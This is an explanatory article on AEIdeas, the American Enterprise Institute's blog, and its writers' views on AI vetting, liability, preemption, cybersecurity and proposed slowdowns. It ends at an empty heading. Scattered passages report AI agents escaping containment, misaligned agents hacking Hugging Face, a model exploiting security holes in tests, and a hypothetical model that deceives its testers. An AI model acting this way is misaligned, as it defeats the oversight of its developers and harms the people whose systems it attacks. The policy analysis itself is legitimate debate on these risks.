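# AEIdeas: the American Enterprise Institute blog on AI policy

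## What is AEIdeas, and who writes about AI there?

AEIdeas is the blog of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. AEI's scholars write short signed posts there on economics, law, foreign policy, politics and technology, and artificial intelligence has become one of its main subjects. Most who write about AI there prefer innovation, existing law and market incentives to new rules made in advance.

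A group of New York businessmen founded AEI in 1938 as the American Enterprise Association. It has long argued for private enterprise and limited government. It is big for a think tank, with revenue of $75.4 million in 2025. In 2024 it set up a Center for Technology, Science, and Energy, which works on AI policy among other things. The center's website carries the blog's technology posts.

### How the blog works

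AEIdeas dates from 2012. In September of that year, the economist Mark Perry announced in *Major CD Announcement* (2012) that his personal blog, Carpe Diem, was moving to AEI's "new AEIdeas website" with its archive of some 9,000 posts. AEIdeas then had channels for economics, foreign and defence policy, politics and public opinion, and society and culture, but none for technology. James Pethokoukis, now its best-known writer on AI, already had a blog there.

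In summer 2026 the technology centre's site listed fifteen recent pieces, and AEI labelled thirteen of them AEIdeas. Six of the thirteen dealt with AI: how the United States governs it, how it affects cybersecurity, how investors finance the buildings and chips it needs, whether nuclear power can supply its electricity, whether it makes workers more valuable, and whether a state may force journalists to disclose their use of it. The other seven covered topics such as the retirement of copper telephone lines, a dispute between Apple and the games company Epic, and online speech.

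A typical post takes a few minutes to read and responds to a recent event. The post on journalists appeared in the same month that New York's legislature passed the bill it criticises. Other posts start from research. One from March 2025, in AEI's *Research Archive*, opens with predictions by OpenAI's Sam Altman and other chief executives that 2025 would bring AI "agents" able to carry out real tasks by themselves, then discusses new experiments in which such agents worked together. The short format suits quick reactions to a bill or paper but leaves little room for evidence, which readers usually have to look for in the bill or study itself.

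Some posts draw on longer work. On 28 February 2025 AEI published a report by Bronwyn Howell, a regular AEIdeas writer, on how institutions and consumers in 31 countries perceive AI. The report uses a label from psychology, WEIRD, for people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Two AEIdeas posts in the next two weeks used the same idea, the first to discuss attitudes to AI and its regulation and the second to discuss privacy rules.

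### What is not AEIdeas

AEI publishes a lot besides the blog, often by the same people, and its website lists everything together. The technology listing for February 2025 is typical. Of its 24 items, dated from 7 to 28 February, 13 are AEIdeas posts. The rest are podcast episodes and other recordings, a report, and articles that first ran in places such as *National Review*, *City Journal* and the *Deseret News*. On 10 February, Mark Jamison, another regular contributor, had both a post on AEIdeas about federal broadband money and an op-ed in *National Review* about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The headings do not always identify blog posts correctly, since AEI files one article from *The Dispatch*, an outside publication, under "Post". The name of the outlet, printed beneath the heading, is more reliable.

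The technology centre's site has the same mixture. Its list from summer 2026 includes "On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation", which ran in *RealClearMarkets*, although it sounds like an AEIdeas post.

*The American Enterprise* is a separate online journal of essays. AEI was introducing it as new in March 2025, when a newsletter from the journal (The American Enterprise, 2025) featured a piece by Pethokoukis on whether transformational AI was imminent. AEI had earlier used the title for a magazine. Pethokoukis also writes *Faster, Please!*, a Substack newsletter.

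Shane Tews hosts "Explain to Shane", a podcast on AEI's channel, and turns conversations from it into AEIdeas posts, so some of the ideas in these posts are the guest's. An episode on web browsers for businesses came out on 13 February 2025, and AEIdeas published written highlights two weeks later. In 2026, a conversation with Kevin Frazier about President Trump's executive order on cybersecurity also became an AEIdeas post.

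### The writers

James Pethokoukis writes about economic growth and technology. According to an undated Breakthrough Institute profile, he is a senior fellow who holds AEI's DeWitt Wallace Chair, edits and writes for AEIdeas, hosts the AEI podcast *Political Economy*, and contributes to CNBC. Before joining AEI, he was Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews and, earlier, business editor of *US News & World Report*.

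Tews covers cybersecurity and internet policy and has the longest list of outside roles. According to an undated biography hosted by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, she is a non-resident senior fellow at AEI and president of Logan Circle Strategies, a consultancy. She chairs the board of TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank, sits on the board of SeedAI, and is vice chair of the Internet Education Foundation, which oversees outside work for the Congressional Internet Caucus. Earlier she ran global policy for Verisign, an internet infrastructure company, and sat on the boards of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association.

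Howell, a New Zealand academic, writes on regulation, particularly how regulators should deal with systems whose failures nobody can predict well. Jamison, an economist at the University of Florida, writes on competition and infrastructure. Daniel Lyons, a law professor at Boston College, covers communications and internet law. John Bailey writes on AI governance. Clay Calvert writes on free speech, which now includes questions about chatbots. In a February 2025 post, Calvert considers whether the output of role-playing chatbots that allegedly harmed minors is protected speech or conduct for which a company can be blamed.

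A small group writes most of the posts. Howell, Tews and Calvert each signed three of the thirteen AEIdeas posts in the February 2025 listing, and Jamison signed two. Pethokoukis signed none, which probably has more to do with how AEI files its posts than with how often Pethokoukis writes.

Anyone looking for AEI's view of AI and jobs will soon come across Michael Strain, who directs its economic policy studies, but little of Strain's writing on AI seems to have appeared on the blog. The February 2025 listing has no post by Strain on any subject, although it is only one page of 76 and covers technology, so an economist's posts might well be elsewhere. Strain writes columns for outside outlets such as *Project Syndicate*, and their arguments are Strain's own, not evidence of what AEIdeas publishes.

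Strain also has a part in AEI's largest project on AI and work, a commission on AI and the American workforce that is separate from the blog. AEI launched it in June 2026 with the Urban Institute, another Washington think tank. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House, lead it. The press release in City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026) lists Strain as one of twenty commissioners, together with the president of the Communications Workers of America and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Brent Orrell, a senior fellow at AEI, co-directs the work, and a final report should follow in 2027. Strain is also a professor of the practice at Georgetown University, according to the university's *Two McCourt Professors Named to Bipartisan AI and Workforce Commission*.

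### Money and independence

Individuals, foundations and corporations fund AEI, which states on its donations page that it accepts no money from any government and "takes no institutional positions". DeSmog's critical profile, *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)*, quotes AEI's explanation that individual scholars "frequently do take positions", which can include openly advocating for or against a bill. A post on AEIdeas therefore represents only the views of the person who signed it.

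AEI does not discuss its donors. It told The Washington Times (2020) that this was a long-standing tradition and that it does no contract research, meaning that a client cannot order a study from it. Outsiders know about its funding from technology companies mostly through the companies themselves.

Three large technology companies, all of which develop AI models, name AEI in their disclosures for 2025. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists the groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from the company's American policy team, including AEI and TechFreedom, whose board Tews chairs. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* includes AEI among the organisations to which its policy office paid $10,000 or more. Meta lists AEI and the Internet Education Foundation among groups it worked with, but this is weaker evidence because Meta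 says only that it sometimes supports such groups' events.

None of the three company lists gives an amount for AEI, so readers can't judge how much the payments matter. A payment at Amazon's threshold would be about 1/7,500 of AEI's yearly revenue, too little to matter much, but the real figure could be many times higher. By contrast, the MacArthur Foundation's *American Enterprise Institute for Public Policy Research* does give an amount, recording a single grant of $1 million over four years, made in 2026.

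The companies also fund many other groups. Google and Amazon both list the Brookings Institution and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Google also lists Public Knowledge, the American Civil Liberties Union, and the Urban Institute, AEI's partner in the workforce commission. If a payment from Google were enough to discredit an argument about AI policy, it would also discredit the arguments of many others in Washington, including people who want far stricter rules than AEI's writers do.

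The money still matters. Amazon writes that it may disagree with the groups it pays but expects its support to "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests". Meta calls for "pro-innovation regulation" of AI, a phrase that would fit on AEIdeas. A donor in this position can pay people who already agree with it, without changing anyone's mind, and so give their side of the argument more salaried writers than it would otherwise have. Contract research rules and editorial firewalls do not prevent this kind of influence, because it does not require anyone to break a rule.

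The sharpest accusation of dependence on Big Tech came from the right, in 2020. Google had threatened to remove *The Federalist*, a conservative website, from its advertising platform. Ben Domenech, the site's co-founder, complained that no scholar from AEI or the libertarian Cato Institute had defended it, and called the two institutes "wholly owned subsidiaries of Big Tech". Senator Ted Cruz repeated the charge. Jesse Blumenthal of the Charles Koch Institute, an ally of the think tanks, told The Washington Times that it was "childish and incorrect" to suppose that serious scholars were taking orders from companies. The scholars' silence was thin evidence for Domenech's charge, because free-market scholars could be expected to stay out of a quarrel over a private company's advertising policy whoever their donors were.

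Tews's position calls for a little more care than the general case because the industry ties are personal. Tews is a consultant and chairs the board of a group that Google funds, while an academic lawyer with an AEI affiliation may have no such ties. A reader of a post on AI rules could reasonably want to know about them. They are a reason to check the post's factual claims and ask what it leaves out, but they cannot show that its reasoning is wrong. For instance, whether licensing would protect large companies from small competitors depends on the effects of licensing.

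### Four terms

Many of these writers' arguments depend on a few terms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next, so a law that defines the frontier by a fixed measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, can go out of date quickly.

*Pre-release approval* means that a developer may not release a model until a government body, or a tester the government recognises, has cleared it. Writers also call this licensing or vetting. The familiar comparison is with medicines in the United States, where a company needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval before it can sell a new drug.

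*Liability* is a developer's duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm it caused. A country can have both liability and pre-release approval. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. Under pre-release approval, an official would have had to decide beforehand whether the model made such attacks too easy. Under liability, a court decides afterwards whether the developer should pay the hospital. The prospect of paying is supposed to make developers careful without an official having to foresee the attack.

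*Preemption* is federal law overriding state law on the same subject. It matters for AI because American states can pass their own AI laws, and a company that operates nationally may have to follow many of them. Preemption determines which level of government makes the rules, but not how strict they are. Congress could preempt state laws and impose strict federal requirements or almost none.

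## How do its writers think AI should be regulated?

Most AEIdeas writers would rather make companies pay for harm after it happens than make them ask permission first. The main exception is John Bailey, who wants the federal government to examine frontier models before release and to decide in advance what it will do when one looks dangerous.

Anthropic's Mythos model set off the argument in 2026. In April the AI company announced that it would not release Mythos to the public, because in tests the model had found and exploited security holes in widely used software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access so that they could strengthen their defences. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in early May the White House was weighing an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models.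 The advocacy group Encode quoted Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, as saying on television that models might go on sale only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

### The case against vetting

Daniel Lyons replied on 8 May, probably also on AEIdeas. AEI's technology centre labels his piece only "Article" and doesn't name an outlet, but its page for Bailey's post looks the same, and AEI lists that post under AEIdeas.

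Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that language models are harder to test than medicines. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks are bounded and testers can measure them. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of internal values and an almost endless range of requests. Lyons borrows Bronwyn Howell's distinction between risk, which applies to drugs, and uncertainty, which applies to models. If developers with full access to a model can't predict its failures, a government certificate would give the public a false sense of security. Startups, unlike large companies, also couldn't afford certification. Lyons would rely on developers to police themselves, on lawsuits when they fail, and on industry standards that develop from the results.

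### Does uncertainty call for fewer checks?

Howell had explained the distinction two years earlier in a podcast interview, *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024). With a new medicine, the people at risk are those who take it, and tests have already given some idea of the unsafe dose. The developer of an AI model doesn't know everything the model can do, and often has no control over who builds on it. Rules written under that uncertainty may block useful things or guard against harms that would never have happened. Howell's example was the rule that required a man to walk with a flag in front of early motor cars. Under this rule, cars were treated like runaway horses, although they were easier to control, and pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car.

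AI models do differ from medicines, but less sharply than Lyons suggests. Regulators approve drugs whose rare side effects show up only after very many people have taken them. A vetting office also wouldn't have to predict everything a model might do. It could ask a narrower question, such as whether the model can break into a hospital's network without expert help. Anthropic answered roughly that kind of question about Mythos before any release. Lyons's evidence that models are unpredictable is that they still hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, but someone testing for hacking skill doesn't need to rule that out.

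Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none. Lyons is therefore right that a certificate of safety would overstate what the tests show. An office could still be worth having if it only stopped the models that failed, without certifying the rest as safe.

Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, starts from the same unknowns and reaches the opposite conclusion. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and for that reason wants checks before, during and after release. Which of them is right depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. Where harm is small and reversible, Howell's concern for lost benefits should prevail, because people learn things from releasing a model that they would not learn in a laboratory. Sexton's case for checks is stronger where a mistake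 could lead to something as serious as a successful attack on a power grid.

Howell was also reassured by a Stanford count of 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, a tiny number compared with the technology's daily use. Past frequencies are a good guide to risk but not to uncertainty. If Howell's own distinction between the two holds, the count is little help in judging a model with abilities that the models of 2023 lacked.

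### Who pays for compliance?

Some invented figures show how the cost argument works. Suppose approval takes six months and costs $20 million per model for documents, outside testers and lawyers. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.2% of it on approval and keeps selling its older models while it waits. A startup that has raised $40 million spends half of it on approval. If it also spends $3 million a month on staff and computing during the wait, that takes another $18 million, leaving $2 million when it reaches the market.

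With a size threshold, such as a rule covering only models that cost more than $500 million to train, this startup pays nothing. Sexton would base coverage on a model's capability and the amount of training behind it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal would regulate large developers as companies, as American law already does in finance and insurance. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in comments to a California working group that a burden on innovation is more worrying where many small startups compete than where a few large, well-funded companies do, as in frontier development.

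Part of the objection still holds. A company growing past the threshold would face the whole cost at once, and a newcomer that reached the frontier cheaply would fall under any test based on capability. Small firms that build products on frontier models would also have to wait for those models. Howell suspects that size-based rules work as a hidden insurance fund, since they confine the riskiest work to companies rich enough to pay for damage. Still, the cost argument is much stronger against the plan reported in May to vet "all new AI models" than against a rule for the largest developers.

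Lyons adds that incumbents may like regulation because it keeps rivals out, and notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. By July 2026, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan that included independent testing and an American-led body, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. This is consistent with Lyons's suspicion, but equally consistent with the idea that the people who build these systems know most about their dangers. Lyons accepts that Altman is sincere.

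### Self-policing and the courts

Lyons's best evidence is Mythos. Anthropic found the problem in its own tests and held the model back, though no law required it to. Lyons says this happened because developers know their own models best and have a reputation and a business to protect.

However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in summer 2026, as LawAI (2026) noted in an event announcement. These failures weaken the case for trusting developers' precautions, but they also give little support to requiring approval before release. Such a rule wouldn't stop a model from escaping while its developer is still testing it, and the AI Security Institute, which had failures of its own, is a government body.

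A bigger difficulty is that self-policing has to work at every company that can build such a model. By early May, Axios was already reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities. Sexton points out that a company can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* warns of a "race to the bottom" without enforceable standards, in which some firms cut corners and others bear the consequences. Reputation disciplines a company when its own customers suffer, but it is a weaker check when the victim is a hospital that never bought the product.

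The remaining option is the courts. Lyons expects lawsuits to show, case by case, which capabilities and design choices cause injury, and expects industry standards to follow. This is plausible for common harms of moderate size, but lawsuits deter very large harms too weakly because a company can lose only what it has. In another invented case, a company worth $5 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss from lawsuits is at most $5 million, so the threat of being sued gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention.

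Compulsory insurance might close some of the gap, but insurers would have to put a price on the danger, and Howell argues that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities. Lyons's process also needs a steady supply of cases. In its comments to California, LawAI observes that frontier development produces few lawsuits unless the harm is very serious, so courts might have little to learn from until something terrible happened.

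Howell is less keen than Lyons to make developers pay. In the 2024 interview, Howell asked what share of the risk society should bear, since AI should benefit everyone. That's a fair question, but having society bear a large share would weaken the incentive Lyons relies on.

### June 2026, and Bailey's reply

The White House stepped back from compulsory vetting, at least formally. Its executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary programme to test frontier models' offensive hacking abilities before release. LawAI says the National Security Agency heads the programme. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the order expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

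On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos for the public. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally stop sensitive technology from going abroad, and Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that they stayed offline worldwide for 18 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials agreed.

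In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, an AEIdeas post of 13 July, Bailey (2026) calls the US approach "vibe policymaking". Bailey complains that the country has no reliable way to measure the risk of a frontier model, no agreed process for acting on it, and no institution built to do either.

Anonymous officials suggested that the cause was that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Bailey replies that the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025, and that the government therefore could not tell a new danger from an old flaw. But a known way around the safeguards may matter more in a model that is better at hacking, so the government might have had a good reason to treat Fable differently.

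Bailey's argument about process is stronger. Weeks later, officials had published no notice of what triggered the restrictions or why they lifted them. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) made the same complaint, that no one knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, described the voluntary programme as involuntary preapproval in *What Should Be Done* (2026). These writers and the Center for American Progress have very different politics but agree about the facts, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain the criticism.

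The Commerce Department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models that companies submit voluntarily. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants it to have at least $100 million. Bailey also wants it to have more funding, and to be connected directly to the national security agencies.

Bailey would give those agencies regular access to models before release, but no control over the release. Testers would score each model's risks, much as security specialists score software flaws, and each level of severity would have a response fixed in advance. He also wants a national standard for independent audits, monitoring after release, and clear rules about who decides, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal. He thinks delay makes this harder because models already help write their successors.

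Bailey's programme is more practical than Lyons's, but it is hard to reconcile with Howell's view of uncertainty, since a score can reflect only the dangers that testers know to look for. Bailey can reply that the monitoring and the scoring would improve together. The post leaves open the harder question of what the fixed response to the worst score would be. If it is "do not release", Bailey has proposed a form of pre-release approval, but if it is anything milder, the government may improvise again when a really dangerous model appears.

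Other writers do choose. Sexton wants a mandatory check, run either by CAISI or by government-licensed private auditors, but admits that an agency may be slow or take orders from the White House, and that auditors paid by the companies they inspect may approve everything. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but would require disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. In Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) look for a course between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises the possibility of a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body might suit Lyons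 better than an "FDA for AI", since practitioners would write many of the rules.

The events of June both supported and weakened Lyons's case. They showed official power over releases going wrong, but more through secrecy and arbitrary decisions, which Lyons had not stressed, than through compliance costs. They also showed that the government can intervene even without a licensing system. Sexton tells people who fear a government veto over new models that one already exists. If so, the practical choice is whether that veto should have published rules, and Bailey's post is more useful for making that choice than Lyons's.

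### Frontier models or the sectors that use them?

Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, an AEIdeas post of 4 December, that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers shouldn't have to manage these risks alone. In September, Howell (2026) told AI leaders in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* to look to themselves for solutions before turning to politicians.

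Koonin argues in a paper for the Hoover Institution that no single country can limit what AI capabilities exist, because the knowledge behind AI is public and the computing power is for sale. A government can, however, regulate what happens within its own industries, which he gives as a reason to favour rules on use. The Carnegie Endowment proposal, by contrast, is based on the view that such rules may miss the most distinctive dangers of frontier development.

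Each is right about different harms. A medical regulator is well placed to judge a diagnostic tool, and a bank regulator can recognise a bad lending model. But no sector regulator oversees criminal gangs. Rules that require hospitals to have better defences can make a gang's work harder, but they don't apply to the gang or the model it uses.

### Cybersecurity

The blog's cybersecurity posts give Howell's view some support. In *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?*, Tews (2026) interviews Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the Federal Communications Commission. Swarztrauber says that for decades companies shipped software quickly and promised to fix it later, but usually didn't. The old code survived because finding its flaws took skilled people a long time. Mythos removed that protection, so much of the danger lies in neglected systems throughout the economy.

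Swarztrauber also explains a dispute over liability. Companies say they won't share information about their security flaws if doing so exposes them to lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share it, but was due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A sceptic could ask why companies that neglected security for years deserve protection, and whether they would improve if they had it. Congress could protect the act of sharing and leave companies liable for the original negligence. Broader immunity would remove some of the lawsuits that Lyons hopes will produce standards.

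The interview also raises a problem for supporters of vetting. Some developers, including Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, the numerical values needed to run them. Swarztrauber warns that a model as powerful as Mythos could become available to download before anyone had time to patch the flaws it can find. Neither Anthropic's restraint nor an American approval office could then undo the release.

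In *Corporate America's AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s Y2K Effort*, an AEIdeas post of 16 October, Pethokoukis (2026) likens companies' defences to their campaign before 2000 to fix software that stored years as two digits and might have failed at the turn of the century. That campaign is an encouraging precedent for how much old code companies can repair when they take a threat seriously. But the Y2K engineers knew what the fault was and when it would take effect, and they had no opponent searching for the places they had missed.

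### Free speech

Clay Calvert objects to some AI rules on constitutional grounds, and cost has little to do with it. According to the summary in AEI's listing, his AEIdeas post on New York's bill to make news organisations disclose their use of generative AI finds serious First Amendment and due process problems. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Readers may well want to know whether a machine wrote an article, but the state would be dictating part of what a newspaper prints, and American courts allow that much less readily than they allow a required factual label on a product.

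The same concern applies to vetting. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration with secret control over releases could demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of approval. Lyons doesn't make this argument, but it may be better than the one about costs to startups, because a size threshold wouldn't address it.

### State laws and preemption

States have passed AI laws while the federal government has improvised. Bailey notes that in July Illinois became the first state to require a third-party audit of AI models, and warns of a "fifty-state patchwork". California and New York also have laws on frontier models. AEI's October report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which is not an AEIdeas post, describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws overlap enough that a developer could probably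 meet much of all three with one set of documents, so the patchwork is still mostly a forecast.

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025) explains that a December 2025 order allows the attorney general to sue states whose AI rules go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national policy, or to withhold federal money from them. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for federal legislation that included preemption of state laws. The same centre's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) notes that five of the framework's seven parts also called for new federal action.

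Bailey blames the patchwork on federal incoherence, which suggests that the remedy is a federal standard and not merely a ban on state ones. AEIdeas posts don't always support preemption. According to AEI's summary, "Cartoon Preemption in Federal Privacy Legislation" objects that a federal privacy bill would override state laws that protect people's data. The same objection would apply to an AI law that cancelled Illinois's audits without replacing them, especially since Bailey wants independent audits nationally.

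## Should AI development be slowed, and would that help China?

AEIdeas opposed an AI slowdown years before the heads of the leading AI companies began to support one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months, whose signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. AEIdeas published *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) in response on 6 April.

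R Street, another free-market think tank, also published the post, under the title *Stop the AI Pause*. That version credits Brent Orrell of AEI, Adam Thierer of R Street and Chris Meserole, who then ran an AI programme at Brookings. All three had just served on an AI commission assembled by the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The commission had published its 120-page report the month before.

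### The case against the 2023 pause

Orrell, Thierer and Meserole begin with the advances in medicine and energy that a pause might delay. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic had told the commission how AI could catch strokes, heart attacks and cancers early and lead to new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. AI was also making nuclear reactors more efficient, and the three writers expected it to help control fusion reactors.

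But the letter asked for less than the freeze on "deployment and research" that they describe. According to Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, which also opposed the letter, it asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time. A hospital could have gone on using and improving its stroke detector. The authors also say that many of the breakthroughs would take years to reach the public anyway. Where progress depends on clinical trials and hospital budgets, a six-month gap in training the largest models would have done patients little harm.

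Their second argument is that the country already had the tools it needed. Civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and rules for particular industries all applied to AI, and courts and agencies could develop new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". They also point to a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and to work by international standards bodies. Lyons took much the same view in 2026. This approach suits a lending model that discriminates, because a regulator can find the fault and order a remedy. But a recall is little use against the kind of system that worried the letter's signatories, one that its makers could not control.

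### What does the Soviet example show?

The third argument is that a unilateral halt would erode the advantages democracies hold over authoritarian competitors such as China. The authors cite the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and "raced ahead with their development".

The Soviet Union did sign the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly run an enormous weapons programme. But the convention had no inspections, so Soviet leaders could cheat with little fear of exposure. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969 and relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack, and it is hard to see what it would have gained by racing the Soviet Union. The Soviet programme never produced a decisive advantage, and in 1979 an anthrax leak from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk.

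The example therefore gives good reason not to trust an unverified promise, but little reason to join the race. Verification may matter even more for AI than the example suggests, because advanced AI is useful in ways that anthrax is not, and a country that cheated could gain far more.

AI might be easier to inspect than biological weapons. A weapons laboratory can hide inside a vaccine factory, whereas some American data centres, according to Brookings, draw power on the scale of gigawatts and hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A reader on the website of the magazine Persuasion quotes the claim that governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence because advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, needs a large and traceable industry. The reader calls this naive, since a better learning algorithm might need no more computing power than today's data centres have. But inspectors would be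 looking for data centres of that size, which weakens the objection. If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed, however, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller sites. They would also have to know what the chips were doing, which is harder than counting them.

The letter had asked "all AI labs" to pause, so the post objects to a unilateral halt that the letter did not propose. The objection is still a fair prediction of what might have happened, since nobody had a way to make Chinese laboratories comply.

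### The developers ask for a slowdown

In 2023 AEIdeas treated the proposed pause as a product of "dystopian AI thinking" and recommended a pause in that thinking instead. By 2026 some of the people building AI systems were also asking for restraint. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

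The dispute became much more public in September. Smith (2026) recounts in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who had stayed at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slowdown. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call.

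Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, traces these calls to a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. For example, a government could cap the computing power that laboratories use for research. Pacing is milder than the 2023 pause in that training continues, but it could last much longer.

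Amodei shares some of the AEI writers' fears about China. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

The developers may still be wrong. Hubinger's 10% is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases, and a company that is ahead may favour a slowdown that applies to everyone. But the developers know the systems well, and many of them stand to lose money from a slowdown, so an answer written for outside critics in 2023 is not an adequate reply to them.

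### "Techno-panic" and a ban on superintelligence

Pethokoukis (2026) responded in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, an AEIdeas post of 21 September, by questioning the motives behind the most drastic proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks). The abundance movement is a loose group of writers and politicians who want America to build more housing, energy and infrastructure, so it is an unlikely source of support for such a ban. According to AEI's summary, people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of "technology-driven market capitalism", and their calls for a ban "were inevitable".

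Some supporters of a ban probably do feel that way. The description fits Altman and Musk poorly, since they have made fortunes from disruption, but they asked for pacing, not a permanent ban. Pethokoukis argues against a permanent ban, which is easier to criticize than pacing. If researchers learned in twenty years how to control a superintelligent system, a permanent ban would still deny people whatever medicines it could discover. A ban that ended once researchers had met a stated safety test would avoid this objection.

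Past false alarms give the charge of panic some support. Reason's article on the 2023 letter lists failed predictions, including one by the head of the Smithsonian Institution that 75% of living animal species would go extinct before 2000. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates. They are less useful for judging whether humanity will survive a new technology, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

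Pethokoukis has made more specific objections in *Faster, Please!*, a newsletter separate from AEIdeas. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) finds the economics of the AI 2040 scenario unconvincing even if its technological argument is right, and wonders about the policies that follow from it. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, Pethokoukis (2026) accuses the "AI safety establishment" of printing permission slips. The economic objection matters for forecasts of growth and jobs, but it matters less for the danger the developers describe, since an AI agent doesn't have to transform the economy to break into another company's computers.

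Not all AEI scholars dismiss instinctive unease about technology. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* discusses an AEI document that cites the bioethicist Leon Kass on the "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that ordinary people's gut reactions are a worthy starting point for ethics. Kass influenced the attempt two decades ago to ban human cloning, and the article observes that the same reasoning could support a ban on superintelligence. Pethokoukis and the AEI document may each be right about different people, but someone who accepts Kass's principle can't reject a ban merely because its supporters find the technology repugnant.

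A laboratory might find that its newest model deceives its testers and is also good enough to design its successor. Opponents of a slowdown, even if they think this very unlikely, should be able to say what ought to happen next, who would stop the work, on what evidence, and what would keep a rival from carrying on. If survival required restraint in even a few such cases, a country would need some means of restraint ready beforehand. Calling worried people risk-averse doesn't answer this, because the danger is real in the hypothetical case.

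The 2023 post's partial answer is that "good actors with AI" will be needed to block bad ones. This makes sense against criminals and hostile states, but it fails when the good actor has lost control of its own system. Supporters of a slowdown also need to explain what evidence would persuade them to end it.

### Can the companies restrain themselves?

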